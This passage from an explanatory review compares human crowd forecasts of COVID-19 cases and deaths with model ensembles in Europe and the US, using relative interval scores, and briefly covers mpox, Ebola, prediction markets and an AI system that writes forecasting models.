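The Hub's two pre-registered evaluations, both by Bracher and colleagues, help fill in the missing weeks. They list the crowd forecast as "epiforecasts-EpiExpert". The two-week-ahead death scores in the first come from forecasts made between 12 October and 7 December, the nine rounds that Bosse and colleagues left out. The second overlaps with the study for two thirds of its rounds. The table shows the crowd's mean WIS divided by that of the Hub's official ensemble.

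| Period and country | Cases, 1 week | Deaths, 1 week | Cases, 2 weeks | Deaths, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020, Germany | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.08 |
| Autumn 2020, Poland | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| Early 2021, Germany | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Early 2021, Poland | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.32 |

At two weeks, the crowd did relatively worse on deaths than on cases in both countries and both periods. The same was true at one week, except in Germany in the autumn. The dates that Bosse and colleagues chose therefore do not fully explain the contrast between cases and deaths. Including the crowd and the renewal model made the official ensemble harder to beat on cases but changed its death scores by only about 5% during the study, so the contrast is, if anything, larger than the table shows.

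The crowd came closest to matching the ensemble's accuracy on deaths in Germany in the autumn, when the link between cases and deaths was changing. After cases levelled off in November, several models predicted that deaths would soon level off too. But cases kept rising among the oldest people, who were the most likely to die. Most of the models didn't account for age, which may be why they predicted too few deaths for several weeks in a row. A fatality ratio estimated from past weeks is unreliable when the mix of patients changes, so the models may have lost some of their usual advantage over the crowd.

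When Bracher and colleagues pooled both evaluation periods, however, the crowd clearly beat the official ensemble on Polish deaths four weeks ahead. No other individual forecast did so for deaths in either country at any horizon. Bosse and colleagues had found the Hub ensemble ahead in Poland at four weeks, so the crowd probably gained its lead in rounds they did not score. The models also had the least to gain from the leading indicator at four weeks, because nearly all of those deaths would follow from cases not yet reported.

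## Does combining human and model forecasts help?

If people and models make different mistakes, combining their forecasts could beat both. Bosse and colleagues tested this by adding different sets of their own forecasts to the Hub ensemble. Adding both the crowd forecast and the renewal model gives the Hub's official ensemble. The table shows the relative WIS for cases, so a value below 1 means the addition helped.

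| Added to the Hub ensemble | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd forecast | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Renewal model | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Adding the crowd forecast to the ensemble reduced the penalty on its case forecasts at every horizon, by 8% to 13%. Adding the renewal model improved the forecasts at one and two weeks but made them worse at longer horizons. At one week, adding both reduced the penalty by 21%, about the sum of the two separate reductions.

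Still, the combination was no better than the crowd alone. The crowd's scores were practically the same as those of the ensemble with both additions at one and two weeks ahead, and clearly better at three and four. But nobody knew in October 2020 that a handful of people would forecast cases so well. The Hub's organisers had to decide what to include before seeing any scores, and including the crowd turned out well.

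Combining human and model forecasts made the ensemble more overconfident. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the part of the score that measures interval width fell by a fifth, and the 90% intervals contained 48% of the outcomes instead of 52%.

### Was it the people, or just one more forecast?

The Hub ensemble had only about five members, so some of the gain may have come simply from adding a sixth. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ensemble size using a year of forecasts for Germany, Poland and three other countries from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. They built ensembles from every combination of models with enough forecasts in common. Larger ensembles scored better and varied less, but most of the improvement came between two and four members, so a sixth should usually bring only a modest gain.

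Adding the renewal model also makes the ensemble larger by one, so it gives a rough check on whether the crowd helped only by increasing the ensemble's size. One week ahead, the renewal model helped almost as much as the crowd did, so the crowd's contribution may have had little to do with human judgement. Four weeks ahead, adding the crowd lowered the penalty by 13% while adding the renewal model raised it by 6%, a difference that ensemble size alone can't explain.

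Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from diversity, whether they mixed different types of model or measured how far apart the predictions were. They compared only models, so their result does not rule out that people help because they reason differently from models. They also found no clear gain from picking the models with the best recent scores, which suggests that the Hub could not easily have improved its ensemble by dropping the weaker members.

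### How a worse model improved the death forecasts

For deaths, the same test gave these results:

| Added to the Hub ensemble | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd forecast | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Renewal model | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Both | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Convolution model | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Bosse and colleagues call the separate contributions of the crowd and the renewal model "largely negative". That description fits the renewal model better than the crowd. Including the crowd helped at one and four weeks ahead, hurt at two and made no difference at three. With 24 outcomes at each horizon, changes of 4% could easily be due to chance.

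The convolution model on its own did worse than the Hub ensemble at every horizon, yet adding it improved the ensemble at all of them. This can happen because the Hub combined forecasts by taking the median. Suppose the outcome is 98 and five models predict 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median and the mean are both 100, an error of 2. Adding a much worse forecast of 40 moves the median to 97.5, halfway between 95 and 100, and reduces its error to 0.5. The mean drops to 90, and its error rises to 8.

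A forecast of 94 would have moved the median exactly as much as the forecast of 40 did, because both lie below the two middle values. A model can therefore help if it errs in a useful direction, however far it overshoots. But an error in the wrong direction can make the median less accurate. If the outcome had been 102, adding the 40 would have raised the median's error from 2 to 4.5.

The convolution model's death forecasts were usually too low. At two weeks, adding it cut the ensemble's average penalty for predicting too high from 52 deaths to 30, while the penalty for predicting too low rose only from 108 to 119. The intervals also narrowed slightly. When Bosse and colleagues combined the forecasts with a mean instead, most of the benefit disappeared, and the convolution model's effect was 0.98, 1.01, 1.03 and 0.91 at one, two, three and four weeks.

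The scores of small median ensembles can also jump up or down with each added model, because the median is the middle forecast when the number of members is odd and the average of the middle two when it is even. Becker and colleagues saw this when they added models one at a time, while the scores of ensembles that used the mean changed more smoothly. Part of the convolution model's contribution may have come from averaging two forecasts instead of using one.

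The choice between mean and median mattered about as much as the choice of members. Without any additions, a mean ensemble would have scored 8% to 12% better than the median ensemble on deaths at one to three weeks. This gain was larger than the one from adding the convolution model, though only slightly at three weeks. On cases, the mean was 4% to 8% worse beyond one week. The effect of adding the crowd forecasts hardly depended on whether the ensemble used the mean or the median. Adding them to a mean ensemble gave relative scores of 0.93, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.89 for cases at one to four weeks, and 0.97, 1.03, 1.02 and 0.96 for deaths.

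### The same test in the United States

In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) deliberately combined human and model forecasts, and used far more people. From January to June 2021, they ran six monthly surveys on Metaculus and five on Good Judgment Open, two websites where members of the public make forecasts. They used predictions from 68 people on Metaculus and 323 on Good Judgment Open, together with 46 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. There were only twelve targets: national cases and deaths in one week per survey, two or three weeks ahead.

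The main practical problem was that people skipped questions. The average human forecaster had missed 71% of the forecasts by the Hub's deadline, compared with 34% for the average model. McAndrew and colleagues wanted to weight forecasters by their past scores, so they had to fill the gaps with estimates based on others' predictions.

Adding human forecasts to the model forecasts improved predictions of cases. The best version lowered the mean weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) by 8,624 cases, but this probably overstates the benefit because it was chosen from more than ten ways of filling in missing forecasts. A simpler version, which gave equal weight to every forecaster with a complete record, lowered the score by about 2,800. For deaths, most versions did no better than the models alone, and some did worse.

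This looks similar to the pattern from Germany and Poland, but it is based on six case outcomes and six death outcomes, all from a period when the epidemic was mostly shrinking. McAndrew and colleagues call the work hypothesis-generating. They suggest asking people to forecast only cases and feeding their answers into a model that forecasts deaths, which would use people's limited time where it seems to help most.

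*Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022), a separate analysis of the same surveys, reports different results. It compares the median of the combined human forecast with that of the US Hub's ensemble. For cases, the average errors were similar, at 33.5% for the human forecast and 32.8% for the ensemble. For deaths, the human forecast had a lower average error (7% against 10%) and was closer to the truth in four of the six surveys.

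The two analyses don't directly contradict each other. Codi and colleagues scored only the medians, while the WIS also depends on the intervals. They also used a percentage error, which gives equal weight to weeks with low and high counts. By their figures, weekly cases fell from about 1.1 million in the first survey to about 90,000 in the last, so the early surveys could easily dominate an average WIS. Still, if people were bad at predicting deaths from cases, their medians should not have beaten the models'.

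### People forecast R_t and a model does the rest

In the German and Polish study, Bosse and colleagues proposed three ways to combine people and models other than averaging their finished forecasts. The first was to widen people's forecast intervals afterwards. The second was to have people adjust a model's output, which would give them a sensible starting point for the uncertainty and let them correct a trend that looked wrong. The third was to have people forecast R_t and use a model to convert it into cases and deaths.

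Forecasting R_t is appealing because a person can think about how a lockdown or a school holiday will change the spread of the virus, while the model handles the delays and the arithmetic. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, tried this over 13 weeks from 24 May to 16 August 2021. They ran it as a public tournament with a leaderboard, weekly emails and prizes of £100, £50 and £25, which attracted 90 participants. The median was 17 participants in any week, compared with 6 forecasters per target in the earlier study. Most people again took part only once, and the researchers made 22% of the forecasts themselves.

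Participants could use either or both of two interfaces. In the earlier app, they forecast cases and deaths directly. The other interface showed the renewal model's estimate of R_t, which they could change for the next four weeks. They could also change it for the previous two, because recent infections had not yet fully shown up in the reported cases. The software then simulated the resulting cases, and a convolution model derived deaths from them.

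The table shows the WIS of two-week-ahead forecasts relative to the European Hub's official ensemble, on both the plain scale and the log scale.

| Forecast | Cases, plain | Cases, log | Deaths, plain | Deaths, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Through R_t | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Both combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

The R_t forecasts of cases were slightly better than the direct ones on the log scale but clearly worse on the natural scale, because they were too high around the July peak. The R_t forecasts of deaths were about twice as bad as the ensemble's on either scale, and their 50% intervals contained only 15% of the outcomes.

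The failure on deaths is weak evidence about how well people can forecast R_t. Participants could preview the cases that their R_t forecast implied, but not the deaths, and they could not change the fatality ratio. The model estimated that ratio from the last four weeks and held it constant, while vaccination, the Delta variant and a shift towards younger patients were all changing it. If the model used a ratio of 4 deaths per 1,000 cases but the true figure had fallen to 3, even a perfect case forecast would produce a death forecast a third too high. Most people who used both interfaces forecast deaths worse through R_t than directly, so the problem wasn't just that different people used the R_t interface.

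The reasonable results on cases are also hard to interpret. Participants could see the implied case curve, so they may have adjusted R_t until the curve looked right, in effect forecasting cases directly. A better test would show participants the implied deaths and let them change the fatality ratio. Bosse and colleagues left these features out of the UK app partly because they lacked time to develop them.

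Combining the direct and R_t forecasts helped on the log scale, even for deaths, where the R_t forecasts were very poor. The UK team combined them with a median, so this may be another case of a bad forecast moving the median in a useful direction. On the plain scale, adding the R_t forecasts made the direct death forecasts worse. Combining self-described experts with non-experts helped more consistently. Two weeks ahead, their combined forecasts beat those of either group alone for both cases and deaths, on both scales.

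### Did the contrast between cases and deaths return?

The direct forecasts are the closest match to those of the German and Polish crowd, but on the plain scale they showed the opposite pattern, scoring 3% worse than the ensemble on cases and 11% better on deaths. The crowd's large lead on cases at four weeks also did not recur. At that horizon, all three kinds of human forecast scored 21% to 30% worse than the ensemble on the plain scale and 2% to 6% worse on the log scale.

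This is weak evidence against the earlier contrast, because there were only 13 forecasts at each horizon, all for one country. Deaths rose steadily through the summer without a peak, which may have made them easy for people to extrapolate. The changing fatality ratio may have reduced the accuracy of some of the Hub's models more than that of people's forecasts. The UK study also combined people's forecasts by taking their median, while the earlier study used the mean.

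Another flaw in the comparison, which the earlier study avoided, is that the European Hub's official ensemble included the combined crowd forecast. The true differences may therefore be somewhat larger than the differences in scores, but the effect is limited because the ensemble typically had nine models for cases and ten for deaths.

### New outbreaks

Human forecasts could be most useful early in an outbreak, before anyone has built good models. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024) studied 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made on Metaculus between May and July 2022, as mpox spread to countries where it had been rare. The combined human forecast beat three simple models at two to eight weeks ahead, but at one week it lost to a model that assumed no trend.

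Most people underestimated the outbreak, and the good scores may be partly due to how the website asked for forecasts. Some questions used a logarithmic scale, on which a curve that looks narrow can extend to very high numbers. This may have made people's intervals wider than they intended, and those intervals happened to include the outcome. The competing forecasts were also weak, since McAndrew and colleagues chose them as simple baselines, not as serious attempts to forecast mpox.

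Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, compared expert forecasts of the epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with those of models built for that outbreak. Between November 2019 and March 2020, they interviewed 15 Ebola experts, who each estimated how likely particular health zones were to pass thresholds of 2 to 20 cases in the following month. Overall, the experts' combined forecast did about as well as two models of how the virus spreads between zones.

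An equal mix of expert and model forecasts did better than the experts alone at the two-case threshold, where the experts had overestimated the risk. But in zones outside the main survey, adding the models made the experts' forecast worse, partly because of how forecasts were scored. Munday and colleagues counted any zone that an expert hadn't named as a forecast of 0%, and only two of those zones reached the threshold in the whole period, so leaving a zone out nearly always earned a good score.

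### Betting markets and AI systems

Financial incentives have not made crowds forecast better than a good ensemble. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared prices on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, with the ensemble of flu models run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Across 16 weekly markets on flu hospitalisations from January to May 2026, the market did worse than the ensemble and most of the individual models.

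They then looked for the mixture of market and ensemble that would have scored best. On two of their three scoring rules, the best mixture gave the market no weight. On the third, it gave the market 18% of the weight and improved the score by less than 1%. They chose the weights after seeing the outcomes, which favours the mixture, so this is fairly strong evidence that these markets could add little to the ensemble. In separate markets on measles, a simple statistical model that used only past case counts also beat the traders.

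This does not generalize to all human forecasts. The flu markets attracted only $15,000 to $25,000 in bets in an average week, and traders bet on impossible outcomes. In the first flu market, they put almost 8% of the probability on cumulative totals lower than the one already reported. Most of the London forecasters probably knew far more about epidemics than a typical trader does. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), a case study, found that experts and one simple model had complementary strengths, and recommended collecting the experts' reasons along with their numbers.

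AI systems have raised the standard that people would have to beat. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that writes forecasting models, partly by recombining existing methods. Its COVID-19 forecasts had an average WIS of 26 across 52 US jurisdictions and four horizons, compared with 29 for the US Hub's ensemble. However, the system was tested retrospectively, whereas the Hub's teams forecast in real time, and the test did not include human forecasters. No published study appears to have scored people, epidemiological models and AI systems on the same epidemic, so it is unclear whether adding a human crowd would still improve an ensemble that included AI-written models.
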